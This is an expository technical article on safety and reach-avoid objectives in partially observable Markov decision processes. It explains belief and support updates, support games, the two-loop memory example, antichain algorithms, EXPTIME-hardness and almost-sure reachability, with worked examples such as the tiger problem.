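# Safety objectives under partial observability: reasoning over beliefs and over sets of possible states

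## Hidden states, beliefs and sets of possible states

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that acts without seeing the true state of its environment. At each step the agent chooses an action, the state changes randomly with probabilities that depend on the action, and the agent receives an observation that may reveal little about the new state. A typical example is a robot with unreliable wheels and sensors in an office building whose corridor junctions look much alike. Researchers also use POMDPs for medical treatment planning, spoken dialogue systems and collision avoidance in autonomous vehicles.

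Safety is harder to reason about in such a model than in one with visible states. An agent that sees the state can check before each action whether it might lead to a bad state. An agent that can't see the state has to rely on what its past actions and observations imply about it. It can keep a probability for every state, or only a list of the states that are still possible. The list is much simpler and is enough for some purposes.

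### The model and the tiger problem

This formulation follows *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998). A POMDP has finite sets of states, actions and observations. A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a takes the environment from state s to state s′. An observation function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability that the agent observes o after action a leads to state s′. If the task involves rewards or penalties, the model also includes a reward function R(s, a). The agent knows all of these functions and the probability of starting in each state, but the current state is hidden from it.

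A policy, which many papers call a "strategy", is a rule that chooses each action from the past actions and observations alone. It may choose at random, but it must treat two runs alike if they have produced the same actions and observations so far, even when their hidden states differ. A policy generally needs memory. A robot that reacted only to its latest observation, for example, would do the same thing at every junction that looks the same.

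The small example in Kaelbling and colleagues' paper has become a standard one. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a large reward behind the other. The model has two states, left and right, for the position of the tiger. The agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. Listening leaves the tiger where it is and gives the report "left" or "right", which is correct with probability 0.85. (Listening costs a little and meeting the tiger costs a great deal; the exact figures matter only once the objective is discounted reward.)

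In the original version, the problem restarts after the agent opens a door, with the tiger behind a random one. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) refers to an episodic version in which opening a door ends the game. That version suits questions about reaching a goal. It needs two more states, *prize* for when the agent opens the right door and *injury* for when it opens the wrong one, and the game never leaves either state once it gets there.

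### Updating a belief and updating a support

The agent's belief b is the probability distribution over the current state, given everything the agent has done and observed. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(b, a, o)

The sum applies the transition probabilities to the old belief, which gives the probability of being in s′ before the agent takes the observation into account. The factor O(s′, a, o) then weights s′ by how likely it was to produce that observation. The denominator P(b, a, o) is the overall probability of observing o after action a from belief b, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

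In the tiger problem, listening does not move the tiger, so the sum is the old b(s′). Suppose the agent starts with probability 0.5 for each side and hears "left". Its new probability for left is (0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85. A second "left" gives (0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.7225 / 0.745, or about 0.970, and a third gives about 0.995. Each "left" multiplies the odds in favour of left by 0.85/0.15, about 5.67, and each "right" divides them by the same number. The belief therefore depends only on the difference between the numbers of "left" and "right" reports, so "left, right, left" produces the same belief as a single "left".

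The support is the set of states to which the belief gives a probability above zero. It has an update of its own. If S is the old support, the new one is

S′ = { s′ : O(s′, a, o) > 0, and T(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in S }

This formula depends only on which probabilities are zero. Fijalkow and colleagues prove that it always gives the support of the new belief. This holds because the numerator in the belief formula is a sum of nonnegative terms, so it is positive for a state exactly when at least one term is positive, which is the condition for that state to belong to S′.

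| Reports so far | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Support |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | {left, right} |
| left | 0.85 | {left, right} |
| left, left | 0.970 | {left, right} |
| left, left, left | 0.995 | {left, right} |
| left, right | 0.5 | {left, right} |

The support never changes while the agent listens. When the tiger is on the right, the agent hears "left" with probability 0.15, so no finite number of "left" reports can rule out the right side. If listening were perfectly reliable, one report would reduce the support to a single state.

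In other models, the support does change. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4, in which square 3 is the goal and the other three look identical. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that would run into a wall stays put. The agent starts with probability 1/3 on each of squares 1, 2 and 4. After it moves east once without seeing the goal, its belief on those squares is 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. After a second such move, its belief is 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. The support stays {1, 2, 4} until the agent sees the goal, when it becomes {3}, because that observation is possible only in square 3.

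Two conventions vary between papers and can confuse readers. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) uses "belief" to mean the set of possible states, or the support. It also assigns each state one fixed observation, whereas Kaelbling and colleagues let a state produce several observations at random. The tiger problem fits the stricter form if each state also records the latest report, so that "tiger left, heard right" and "tiger left, heard left" become separate states. The agent then knows which report the state contains, but is as uncertain about the tiger as in the original version.

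### The belief MDP and its finite counterpart

Since the agent can always compute its belief, it can treat the belief as the state of a new process, called the belief MDP. (A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model of the same kind in which the agent sees the state.) Taking action a in belief b produces observation o with probability P(b, a, o), and the agent then updates its belief to b′. The reward for taking a in b is the average of R(s, a) over the states, weighted by b. Kaelbling and colleagues concede that this looks odd, as if the agent earned a reward for merely believing that it is in a good state. But when the model is correct, the belief gives the true probabilities of the states, so this average is the agent's expected reward.

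The construction goes back to *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965). It works because the belief is a sufficient summary of the history, so an agent that has its belief gains nothing from remembering more. The future depends on the past only through the current state, and the belief is the distribution of that state given the past. Suppose that two histories end in the same belief. Any action then has the same chance of producing each observation after either history, and each observation leads to the same new belief. By induction, the whole future has the same distribution after both histories if the agent continues in the same way. If a policy does better after one history than after the other, the agent can use the better continuation after both.

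The argument needs a precaution when the agent's task concerns something that may already have happened, because a belief about the current state does not record whether the environment passed through a bad state earlier. The usual remedy is to make bad states and goal states absorbing, so that the environment never leaves them once it has entered. Fijalkow and colleagues illustrate the problem with a goal state from which every action leads to a dead end. An agent in that state has already reached the goal, so its probability of success is 1, but a calculation based only on the next state gives 0.

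The drawback of the belief MDP is its size. Beliefs form a continuum, and even a single starting belief can lead to infinitely many others. In the tiger problem, after d more reports of "left" than of "right", the probability that the tiger is on the left is 17ᵈ / (17ᵈ + 3ᵈ), which is different for every whole number d. When transitions and observations are both deterministic, only finitely many beliefs can follow from a given starting belief, but in general an algorithm cannot examine every reachable belief one by one.

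Such a list is possible for supports because there are finitely many. A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states, and so at most that many supports. Two states allow three supports, {left}, {right} and {left, right}; ten states allow 1,023, and thirty allow more than a billion. The support MDP has these sets as its states, and an action leads from a set S to each updated set S′ that some possible observation produces. These transitions can have any positive probabilities, because only their existence matters. If an opponent rather than chance picks the next observation, the support MDP becomes the support game. A support game is solved in the next section.

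The support MDP therefore leaves out how reliable the evidence is. It would be the same if listening were right with probability 0.65 instead of the original 0.85, even though the agent would then need a lead of nine reports, rather than three, to become as confident.

### What the agent may have to achieve

Objectives for a POMDP fall into two groups. Those in the first group apply to runs, which are infinite sequences of states, actions and observations. Each run either meets the objective or fails it.

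- Safety: the run never enters a bad state.
- Reachability: the run enters a goal state at some step.
- Reach-avoid: the run enters a goal state and never enters a bad state.

Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009), in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, use a slightly weaker form of the third objective. Their "until" objective requires the run to stay within permitted states only until it reaches the goal. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, make both the goal states and the bad states absorbing, and under that assumption the two forms are equivalent.

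The second group of objectives concerns amounts of reward. The rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and a cost is a negative reward.

- Discounted reward: the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- Total reward: the expected value of r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …, with no discount.
- Long-run average reward: the limit, as N grows, of the expected reward over the first N steps divided by N (the lower limit, if the sequence does not settle).

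An agent that maximises discounted reward behaves as if the run had probability 1 − γ of ending at each step, so distant rewards count for little. Total reward makes sense mainly when rewards or costs eventually stop, for instance when the agent reaches a goal. A long-run average is unaffected by anything that happens only at the beginning.

### How certain success has to be

For safety, reachability and reach-avoid, we also need to specify how reliably a policy must succeed. A policy meets an objective *surely* if every run it can produce meets the objective. *Resolving Nondeterminism with Randomness* (2025) defines the word the same way for games against an opponent. A policy meets an objective *almost surely* if it does so with probability 1, and *with positive probability* if it does so with probability above 0.

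The episodic tiger problem shows the difference between the first two. Suppose the agent listens until it has heard one report two more times than the other, and then opens the door on the opposite side. Whenever the two counts are level, the next two reports agree with probability 0.745, in which case the agent opens a door. The probability that it is still listening after ten reports is therefore 0.255⁵, or about 0.001, and this tends to zero as the reports continue. So the agent opens a door almost surely, but not surely, because the reports could alternate forever.

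For safety, there is no difference between staying safe surely and staying safe with probability 1. An unsafe run enters a bad state after finitely many steps, and any finite sequence of events that can happen has a probability above zero. So if a policy allows even one unsafe run, its probability of staying safe is below 1. In the tiger problem, an agent that listens forever is surely safe but never gets the prize.

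A second example is the reach-avoid objective of getting the prize without an injury. Opening a door at once succeeds with probability 0.5, so a policy can meet the objective with positive probability. Waiting for a lead of one report raises this to 0.85, a lead of two to about 0.970 and a lead of three to about 0.995. No policy reaches 1, because both positions of the tiger are still in the support whenever the agent opens a door, so it may open the wrong one, and an agent that never opens a door cannot get the prize.

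The *value* is the best probability that policies can approach, even if no single policy attains it. Here the value is 1, because a large enough lead brings the probability of success arbitrarily close to 1, but no policy wins almost surely. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol call this "limit-sure" winning. For discounted, total and average reward, the value is the best expected reward that policies can approach.

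A question about probability 0 or 1 is *qualitative*, and a question about some other threshold, or about an expected amount, is *quantitative*. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol argue that qualitative questions are useful in practice because errors in the transition probabilities do not change their answers. An engineer who estimates the reliability of listening at 0.85 when it is really 0.80 will still get the right answer about what can be achieved with probability 1.

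This robustness has a drawback, because an agent that tracks only supports cannot distinguish a model in which listening helps from one in which it is useless. If listening gives the correct side with probability 0.5, the support MDP is the same as before. Listening forever is still safe, and still no policy gets the prize almost surely. But the value of the reach-avoid objective drops from 1 to 0.5, because listening no longer improves on a guess.

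## Staying safe for ever: two loops the agent cannot tell apart

To work out whether and how it can stay safe for ever, an agent that has to avoid the bad states with certainty needs only the support of its belief, not the probabilities. A small model from Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger illustrates this with an agent that has to count its steps because its observations do not tell it where it is.

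### The model and its six supports

The model has a start state, a bad state that the environment cannot leave, and two loops. Loop A has two states, A1 and A2, and loop B has three, B1, B2 and B3. The agent recognises the start state, but all five loop states produce the same observation. The agent can take action 1, action 2 or a reset action, #.

From the start, action 1 or 2 takes the environment to A1 or B1, each with probability 1/2. Inside the loops, action 1 leads to the bad state from A2, and action 2 does so from B3. Otherwise, a numbered action moves the environment to the next state in the same loop or back to the start, each with probability 1/2. The reset action, #, takes the environment back to the start with certainty from A2 and B3, the last states of the two loops. From the start or any other loop state, it leads to the bad state.

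An agent that could see the state could stay safe by playing action 2 for ever in loop A and action 1 in loop B. This agent does not know which loop it is in, but it can count how many times in a row it has observed a loop. After one such observation, the support is {A1, B1}. Each further step moves both possible positions forward by one. Because 6 is the least common multiple of 2 and 3, they first reach the ends of their loops together at the sixth observation.

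| Loop observations in a row | Support | Safe actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {A1, B1} | 1, 2 |
| 2 | {A2, B2} | 2 |
| 3 | {A1, B3} | 1 |
| 4 | {A2, B1} | 2 |
| 5 | {A1, B2} | 1, 2 |
| 6 | {A2, B3} | # |

An action is safe in a support only if it is safe in every state of that support. In {A2, B3}, action 1 would be fatal in A2 and action 2 in B3, so only # remains, which is safe because both possible positions are at the end of their loops. In each of the other five supports, at least one position is not at the end, so # might lead to the bad state. In {A2, B2}, for example, # is safe from A2 but not from B2.

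The agent can therefore stay safe for ever by counting loop observations, playing a safe action from the table each time, and resetting the count whenever it returns to the start.

The agent could also find out which loop it is in, but only by taking a risk. Suppose it plays action 1 in {A2, B2}. If it then observes a loop again, it must have been in B2 and now be in B3, so it can safely continue with action 1. But if it was in A2, it is now in the bad state. An agent that has to be certain of safety therefore cannot use this test.

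### The support game

The same reasoning works for any POMDP. The agent can be seen as playing a game against an opponent, in which the position is the current support. From a support S, the agent picks an action. The opponent then picks any observation that this action could produce from some state in S, and the support update gives the next position, S′. The agent loses if the support ever contains a bad state. In the two-loop model, after a safe numbered action, the opponent can either send the agent back to the start or keep it in the loops, which moves it to the next row of the table.

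Both players know the support, so nothing in this game is hidden. The game's positions represent the agent's uncertainty about its state in the POMDP, since the agent knows its support even when it does not know its state.

A support could contain both good and bad states if they look alike. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger avoid this by splitting every new support into a safe part and a bad part, as if the agent could see that it had failed. This does not change who wins. Chatterjee and Doyen point out in *The Complexity of Partial-Observation Parity Games* that seeing an absorbing bad state cannot help the agent, because the agent has already lost.

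### Finding the supports from which the agent can stay safe

Doyen and Raskin, in *Games with Imperfect Information*, give the standard algorithm for a safety game with nothing hidden. Applied to supports, it begins with W₀, the set of all supports that contain no bad state. It then computes

Wᵢ₊₁ = W₀ ∩ Cpre(Wᵢ)

where Cpre(W), the "controllable predecessor" of W, is the set of supports in which some action leads to a member of W whatever observation follows. In other words, each round deletes the supports in which every action might lead out of the current set. Wᵢ contains the supports from which the agent can stay safe for at least i more steps. The sets never grow, so they stop changing after at most as many rounds as W₀ has members. The set that remains is the winning region.

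In the two-loop model, W₀ has 32 members: {start} and the 31 non-empty sets of loop states. No support contains both the start and a loop state, because the agent can tell the start from the loop states. The algorithm proceeds as follows.

- Round 1 deletes the seven supports that contain A2, B3 and at least one other state. Every action is dangerous in these.
- Round 2 deletes five more. One of them is {A1, B1, B2}, from which actions 1 and 2 can both lead to {A2, B2, B3}.
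- Round 3 deletes {A1, A2, B1} and {A2, B1, B2}.
- Round 4 deletes {A1, B1, B3}. From there the agent can safely play action 1, then 2, then 1, but it may then be in {A2, B1, B3}, where it has no safe action.
- Round 5 deletes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

The winning region contains 17 supports: {start}, the six in the table, the five single loop states, {A1, A2}, and the four sets of two or more states that are all in loop B. The other 15 sets of loop states are losing only because the agent is uncertain which state it is in, since each of their states would be winning on its own.

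To avoid rechecking every support in each round, a program can keep a list of the usable actions for each support. When it deletes a support, it crosses out the actions that might lead there, then deletes any support whose list is now empty. It handles each transition once, so the running time is linear in the size of the support game. *Revelations* (2024) uses a safety game of this kind, also solved in linear time, to decide whether a policy can keep the support within a given collection with positive probability.

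### Why the algorithm is correct

Suppose first that a support survives every round. Then the agent has an action from that support that leads only to surviving supports, whatever it observes. It plays such an action, updates the support and repeats, so every support it reaches is a surviving one. The true state is always in the current support, and no surviving support contains a bad state, so the environment never enters a bad state.

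Now suppose the algorithm deletes a support S in round k. We claim that, under every policy, some possible run from S reaches a bad state within k steps. The policy's next action a cannot depend on which state of S is the true one. If the policy is randomized, let a be any action it might choose. Because the algorithm deleted S in round k, some observation after a leads to a support S′ that either contains a bad state or was deleted in an earlier round.

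If S′ contains a bad state, a run can reach it in one step. If S′ was removed from the set earlier, then by induction some state s′ in S′ begins a run that reaches a bad state within k − 1 steps. By the rule for updating supports, some state s in S can move to s′ after action a and produce the right observation. Adding this step at the front gives a run that reaches a bad state within k steps from s, and the agent might be in s because s belongs to the support S.

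This second half of the proof relies on a policy having to choose one action for the whole support. In the support {A1, A2, B3}, for example, action 1 is safe in A1 and B3, action 2 in A1 and A2, and # in A2 and B3. Each state has two safe actions, but no action is safe in all three.

In *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information*, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007) prove a more general version, in which the agent plays against an opponent from the beginning and the objective can be any condition on the sequence of observations and actions. They show that the agent can surely win the original game exactly when it can surely win the support game. Safety is easier because a finite run is enough to show that a policy has failed, while for other objectives the failure may show only in an infinite run. They prove that such a run exists using König's lemma, the result that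 an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each point contains an infinite path.

### Why the probabilities do not matter

The support game replaces chance with an opponent who always picks the worst observation. The unsafe runs in the proof are finite, so chance would also produce them with positive probability. This is why we can treat chance as an adversary when the agent must stay safe almost surely, as *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2013) notes. The algorithm's answer therefore holds for both sure and almost-sure safety.

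Suppose an agent in the two-loop model follows the table except that it mistakenly plays action 1 in {A2, B3}. On each trip from the start, it enters loop A with probability 1/2 and stays in the loops for the next five steps with probability 1/32, so the mistake takes it to the bad state with probability 1/64 per trip. After 300 trips, the probability that it is still safe is (63/64)³⁰⁰, or about 0.009. Over an infinite run, it reaches the bad state with probability 1.

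If a numbered action sent the agent back to the start with probability 0.99 instead of 0.5, only one trip in ten billion would reach {A2, B3}, but the supports, the table and the winning region would stay the same. The algorithm treats a danger that almost never arises the same way as a common one. If no policy is certain to be safe, the algorithm doesn't show which one comes closest.

Choosing actions at random does not help either. Suppose a randomised policy is safe on every run. If the agent replaces each random choice with one fixed action that it might have picked, every run of the new policy is also a possible run of the old one. The new policy is therefore safe too, and needs no more memory.

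### Storing only the largest winning supports

If a support is winning, so is every non-empty subset of it, because the agent can play as if it had not ruled out the extra states. After any action and observation, the update of the smaller set is contained in the update of the larger one, so a policy that keeps the larger set free of bad states also keeps the smaller one free of them. Junges and colleagues use the same property for the reach-avoid objective.

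A union of winning supports is not always winning. In the two-loop model, {A1, A2} and {B1, B2, B3} are both winning, but their union is not. An algorithm therefore cannot classify the states one at a time and combine the results, but it can store only the winning supports that are not contained in larger winning ones. These form an *antichain*, a family of sets in which no member contains another. In the two-loop model, the antichain has nine members: {start}, {A1, A2}, {B1, B2, B3} and the six supports in the table. These nine represent all 17 winning supports. To test whether a support is winning, the program checks whether it is a subset of one of the nine.

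The whole calculation can run on antichains. In each round, the program finds the largest sets in which some action is suitable, meaning that every support it might lead to fits inside a member of the current antichain. Because the program never builds the full support game, the method also applies to some systems for which that game is impossible to build. *A Lattice Theory for Solving Games of Imperfect Information*, by De Wulf, Doyen and Raskin, developed the method and used it to show that a control problem is decidable for rectangular automata, which combine discrete steps with continuous change.

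The 2007 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues extends the method from safety to all objectives that finite automata on infinite sequences can express. Kuijper and van de Pol's CEDAR algorithm simplifies the calculation in each round by storing each set together with the moves it allows.

### Reif's powerset construction

The idea of playing on sets of possible states comes from the theory of games, where it is usually called the *powerset construction* or *subset construction*. Reif and Peterson (1981), in *Decision Algorithms for Multiplayer Games of Incomplete Information*, write that it was first used for two-player games in a conference paper, *Universal games of incomplete information* (Reif, 1979). Most later authors cite the journal article, *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* (Reif, 1984). Reif studied games in which each player can hide part of the position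 from the other.

Reif and Peterson distinguish between winning such a game and merely not losing it. Play may go on for ever under a strategy that never loses, so not losing is a safety objective. After removing the hidden information, they solve this problem essentially as described above, by first marking every position as acceptable and then revising the marks until nothing changes.

They also show that the construction works for a team of players if the members can be ordered so that each sees everything the next one sees. Without such an order, the problem can be undecidable, even if the team only wants to avoid losing. Two agents that each see something the other cannot are therefore much harder to analyse than a single agent that sees very little.

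### How much time the problem takes

With fully visible states, an algorithm can solve a safety game in time linear in its size. With hidden states, the support game can have 2ⁿ − 1 positions for n states, so the same algorithm may take time exponential in n. No algorithm can avoid exponential time in general, because deciding whether some policy can stay safe almost surely is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it can be solved in exponential time and is at least as hard as every other problem that can. Sources credit the hardness result differently. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* derives it from Reif's work. Chatterjee and Doyen credit Reif with the result for reachability games, and credit Berwanger and Doyen's *On the Power of Imperfect Information* (2008) with the result for safety games.

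The 2007 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues gives one proof in detail. It starts from a computer with a limited memory tape, in which two players take turns choosing the next step. One wants the computer to accept its input, and the other wants it to reject. Deciding who wins is known to be EXPTIME-hard. The proof turns this into a game with hidden states. The agent makes the choices of the player who wants the computer to accept, and must also announce the symbol the computer is reading. If the agent could lie about the symbol, it could make the computer accept anything.

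A game that recorded the whole tape in its state would be far too large. A tape of 20 cells, each with one of three symbols, has about 3.5 billion possible contents. So the hidden state records only one cell and its current symbol, which gives 60 combinations. The opponent secretly chooses the cell at the beginning, and the game enters a losing state if the agent ever announces a wrong symbol for it. Since the agent does not know which cell the opponent chose, it has to announce the correct symbol for every cell.

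The support then contains one possible state for each cell, and together these states describe the whole tape. So a small number of hidden states can make the agent track a very large amount of information.

In this form, the agent's objective is to reach acceptance. To turn it into a safety objective, we can make the computer count its steps and reject when it runs out of time, as Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger do in a related proof. Every faithful simulation then ends, so the agent reaches acceptance exactly when it avoids both rejection and the losing state.

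Berwanger and Doyen instead use loops like those in the two-loop model as a clock. Without the reset action #, an agent that entered the loops would have five safe moves and then none. Loops of length 2, 3 and 5 would allow 29 safe moves. With the first n primes as lengths, the number of safe moves is more than 2ⁿ, while the number of loop states grows only about as fast as n² log n.

Such a clock can turn a reachability objective into a safety objective. If an agent can surely reach its goal, it can do so without repeating a support, and so in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. We can therefore require it to reach the goal before the clock runs out. At the start, the opponent secretly chooses whether to play the real game or run one of the loops. The agent cannot tell which, so it has to choose actions that work for both.

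The hardness results concern the worst case, and some models are much easier. Puchala and Rabinovich (2017), in *Parity Games, Imperfect Information and Structural Complexity*, consider games with a fixed limit on how many states can look alike. If 30 states fall into ten groups of three, and the agent always knows which group it is in, there are at most 70 possible supports, seven for each group. If all 30 states look alike, there can be more than a billion. Puchala and Rabinovich also show that without such a limit, reachability games stay EXPTIME-hard even on graphs with a very simple structure.

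### How much memory the agent needs

If an agent can see the states and is able to stay safe, it can do so without memory by choosing a suitable action for each state. An agent that can't see the states may have to remember its support, which could be any of up to 2ⁿ − 1 sets. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger designed their loops to prove that exponential memory is sometimes unavoidable.

In the two-loop model, the agent needs at least six memory states. All its observations in the loops are the same, so it must use its memory to decide when to reset. It must play # after the sixth observation, but not after any of the first five. With fewer than six memory states, one would come up twice during the count. From then on the agent would repeat itself, so it would either reset too early or miss the reset. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger prove that even a randomised agent has zero probability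 of staying safe for ever if it has too little memory.

Longer loops make the requirement grow quickly. The general model has one loop for each of the first n prime numbers, and one numbered action that is fatal at the end of each loop. The reset action works only at the end of a loop, so it is safe only when every possible position is at the end of its loop.

| Loop lengths | Loop states | Memory states needed |
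|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 10 | 30 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 | 17 | 210 |
| the first ten primes, 2 to 29 | 129 | 6,469,693,230 |

Antichains do not help much here. With loops of length 2, 3, 5 and 7, the agent passes through 210 different supports, each with one state from every loop. None of these is contained in a larger winning support, because any added loop state would not be at the end of its loop when the agent has to reset. An antichain algorithm therefore has to store all 210.

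The agent needs this much memory because it must be certain to stay safe for ever. With these four loops, an agent could count correctly up to 30 and then play anything. It would go wrong only if it stayed in the loops for more than 30 observations in a row, which happens on fewer than one trip in a billion, so it would almost certainly stay safe for millions of trips. But if it keeps going for ever, it will enter the bad state with probability 1 unless its later actions are also safe, and that requires all 210 memory states.

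## Reaching a goal without entering a bad state

An agent that only has to stay safe can wait forever, but one that must also reach a goal eventually has to act, and it may first need information that arrives only by chance. Supports still determine whether the agent can succeed with probability 1, but the opponent in the support game is now too strong.

### A look that works half the time

Suppose the agent is in one of two states, s₁ and s₂, that look alike. Action a leads to the goal from s₁ and to disaster from s₂, and action b does the reverse. The agent can also look. Looking leaves the state unchanged and reveals it with probability 1/2; otherwise the agent learns nothing. The goal and the disaster are both absorbing, and the agent notices when it arrives in either. (A goal that the agent can reach without noticing raises further problems.)

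The agent starts with the support {s₁, s₂}. Either a or b might lead to disaster, so the only safe action is to look. A successful look reduces the support to {s₁} or {s₂}, and the agent can then play whichever of a and b is safe in that state.

If the agent keeps looking until a look succeeds, the probability that the first n looks all fail is 1/2ⁿ, which is about 0.001 for ten looks. On average it needs two looks. It never enters the disaster state, and it reaches the goal almost surely, but not surely, because every look could fail. No other policy gives a stronger guarantee. While the looks keep failing, the support stays {s₁, s₂}, so playing a or b may lead to the disaster state.

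This works equally well from the beliefs (0.5, 0.5) and (0.99, 0.01). A failed look is equally likely in both states, so it leaves the belief unchanged, and the agent needs two looks on average in either case. With the second belief, the agent could also play a at once and succeed with probability 0.99, but this doesn't help if it has to succeed with probability 1.

### Why an opponent is too strong

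In the support game, the opponent would make every look fail, so the agent would have to keep looking forever or gamble. The support {s₁, s₂} would therefore be losing in that game, although the agent can win from it with probability 1.

Replacing chance with an opponent does not change the answer for safety, because every unsafe run fails after finitely many steps. It can change the answer for reaching a goal, because a run that never reaches the goal fails only in the limit. For example, the run in which every look fails has probability 0, but an opponent could choose it.

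Researchers in automated planning make the same distinction. They call a policy *strong* if it reaches the goal however the actions turn out, and *strong cyclic* if it may have to keep trying until its actions happen to have the outcomes it needs. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021) describes actions as adversarial in the first case and fair in the second. In *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*, Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015) note that almost-sure reachability in a POMDP is equivalent to strong cyclic planning with hidden states.

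A run is fair if, whenever it takes the same action in the same state infinitely often, each possible outcome also occurs infinitely often. A fair opponent can make a look fail any finite number of times, but not forever. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2019) shows that when the states are visible, a finite-memory policy reaches the goal on every fair run exactly when it reaches the goal with probability 1.

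This equivalence does not extend to more complicated objectives. One of Aminof and colleagues' examples has three states in a row, left, middle and right, with a random choice of exit from the middle. With probability 1, a run eventually goes from left to middle and straight back to left. But a run that alternates between left and right never does this, and it is still fair because it uses both exits infinitely often.

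When states are hidden, fairness has to apply to the hidden state as well as to the support. Suppose we change the model so that a look reveals s₁ half the time but never reveals s₂. A look can then take the support from {s₁, s₂} to {s₁}. In the support MDP, this transition has a fixed positive probability, so an agent that keeps looking will almost surely reach {s₁} and can then reach the goal. But if the true state is s₂, every look will fail to reveal it. Each failed look halves the odds that the state is s₁, so the real probability of the transition shrinks towards zero.

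The support MDP is therefore too optimistic here, even though the agent notices when it reaches the goal. *Revelations* gives another POMDP whose support MDP is too optimistic. To avoid this error, an algorithm must check that every state in the support has a path to the goal, not just that there is a path from one support to another.

### What decides whether a support is winning

Junges, Jansen and Seshia's paper sets out several properties of the winning region that the algorithms rely on. One is that beliefs with the same support win or lose together. If an agent follows a fixed policy from belief b, its probability of failure is

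P(failure from b) = Σₛ b(s) · P(failure from s)

where each term on the right uses the same policy. The sum is zero only if the policy never fails, except with probability 0, from any state in the support. In that case it also wins from every other belief with that support. The argument works only for a failure probability of zero. If the agent were allowed to fail with probability 0.05, it could play a at once from (0.99, 0.01) but not from (0.5, 0.5).

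As with safety, the same policy has to work from every state in the support. If the agent could not look, {s₁} and {s₂} would each be winning, but {s₁, s₂} would not. Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026) call this the "common policy issue" in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*. They show that planners that assign a reward to each state separately can wrongly treat a belief as good because each of its states would be good if the agent could see it.

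A single policy can, however, win from every support in the winning region. As Junges and colleagues point out, the agent always knows its support, so it can act differently in different supports. But keeping the agent inside the region doesn't guarantee that it reaches the goal. From {s₁}, both a and look keep it inside, but an agent that kept choosing look would never reach the goal.

One solution is to choose at random among all the actions that cannot lead out of the region. From every state in every winning support, some sequence of these actions can lead to the goal. Because there are finitely many combinations of state and support, there are a number of steps N and a probability p > 0 such that the agent always has at least probability p of reaching the goal within the next N steps. The probability that it has not reached the goal after kN steps is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which tends to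 zero as k grows.

As with safety, the region depends only on which transitions and observations are possible. If a look succeeded with probability 0.001 instead of 0.5, the agent would need 1,000 looks on average, but the region would be the same. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) use this in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* to compute regions for systems whose probabilities nobody has measured.

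The list of possible transitions does have to be right. For pure safety, an engineer can safely include transitions that may not exist, since these can only shrink the winning region. With a goal, an extra transition can also make a losing set appear winning. For example, an engineer who wrongly believed that a look could reveal s₂ would count {s₁, s₂} as winning in the changed model.

Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger prove that deciding whether a policy can reach a goal almost surely is EXPTIME-complete, and that the policy may need exponential memory. They show the need for memory with loops like those in the safety example. The agent has two actions. *Tick* moves it one step round its loop, and # leads to the goal from the last state of a loop and to a dead end from anywhere else. The agent must count as many steps as in the safety example before it can play #. Reaching a goal with positive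 probability is much easier, because an agent that picks among all its actions at random will do so whenever some path leads to the goal.

### Computing the region from all the supports

The most direct method lists every support that the agent could reach and then removes the losing ones:

1. Start with all supports that contain no bad state.
2. For each remaining support, keep the actions that lead only to remaining supports, whatever the agent observes.
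3. Delete every support that contains a state from which these actions offer no path to the goal.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Step 3 distinguishes this algorithm from the one for pure safety, which deletes a support only when it has no usable action left. To carry out this step, the program tracks the hidden state and the support together. In the original model, the path from s₁ in {s₁, s₂} is a successful look followed by action a, and the path from s₂ is a successful look followed by action b, so the program keeps {s₁, s₂}. In the model where a look never reveals s₂, s₂ has no such path, so the program deletes {s₁, s₂}.

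This method is complete, meaning it finds the whole winning region, but it may have to list exponentially many supports. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) reports that building the support MDP was feasible for three of its four test problems, but the fourth, Refuel, had too many reachable supports.

A program can try to save space by storing the supports in a *decision diagram*, a graph that represents a large set of bit strings by sharing the parts that repeat. Junges and colleagues write each support as a string with one bit per state. They split each step of the support MDP into two, so that the program first picks an action and an observation and then updates all the bits at once. They use an existing model checker, Storm, for the rest of the computation. Bertoli, Cimatti and Pistore proposed a similar method for strong cyclic planning in 2006.

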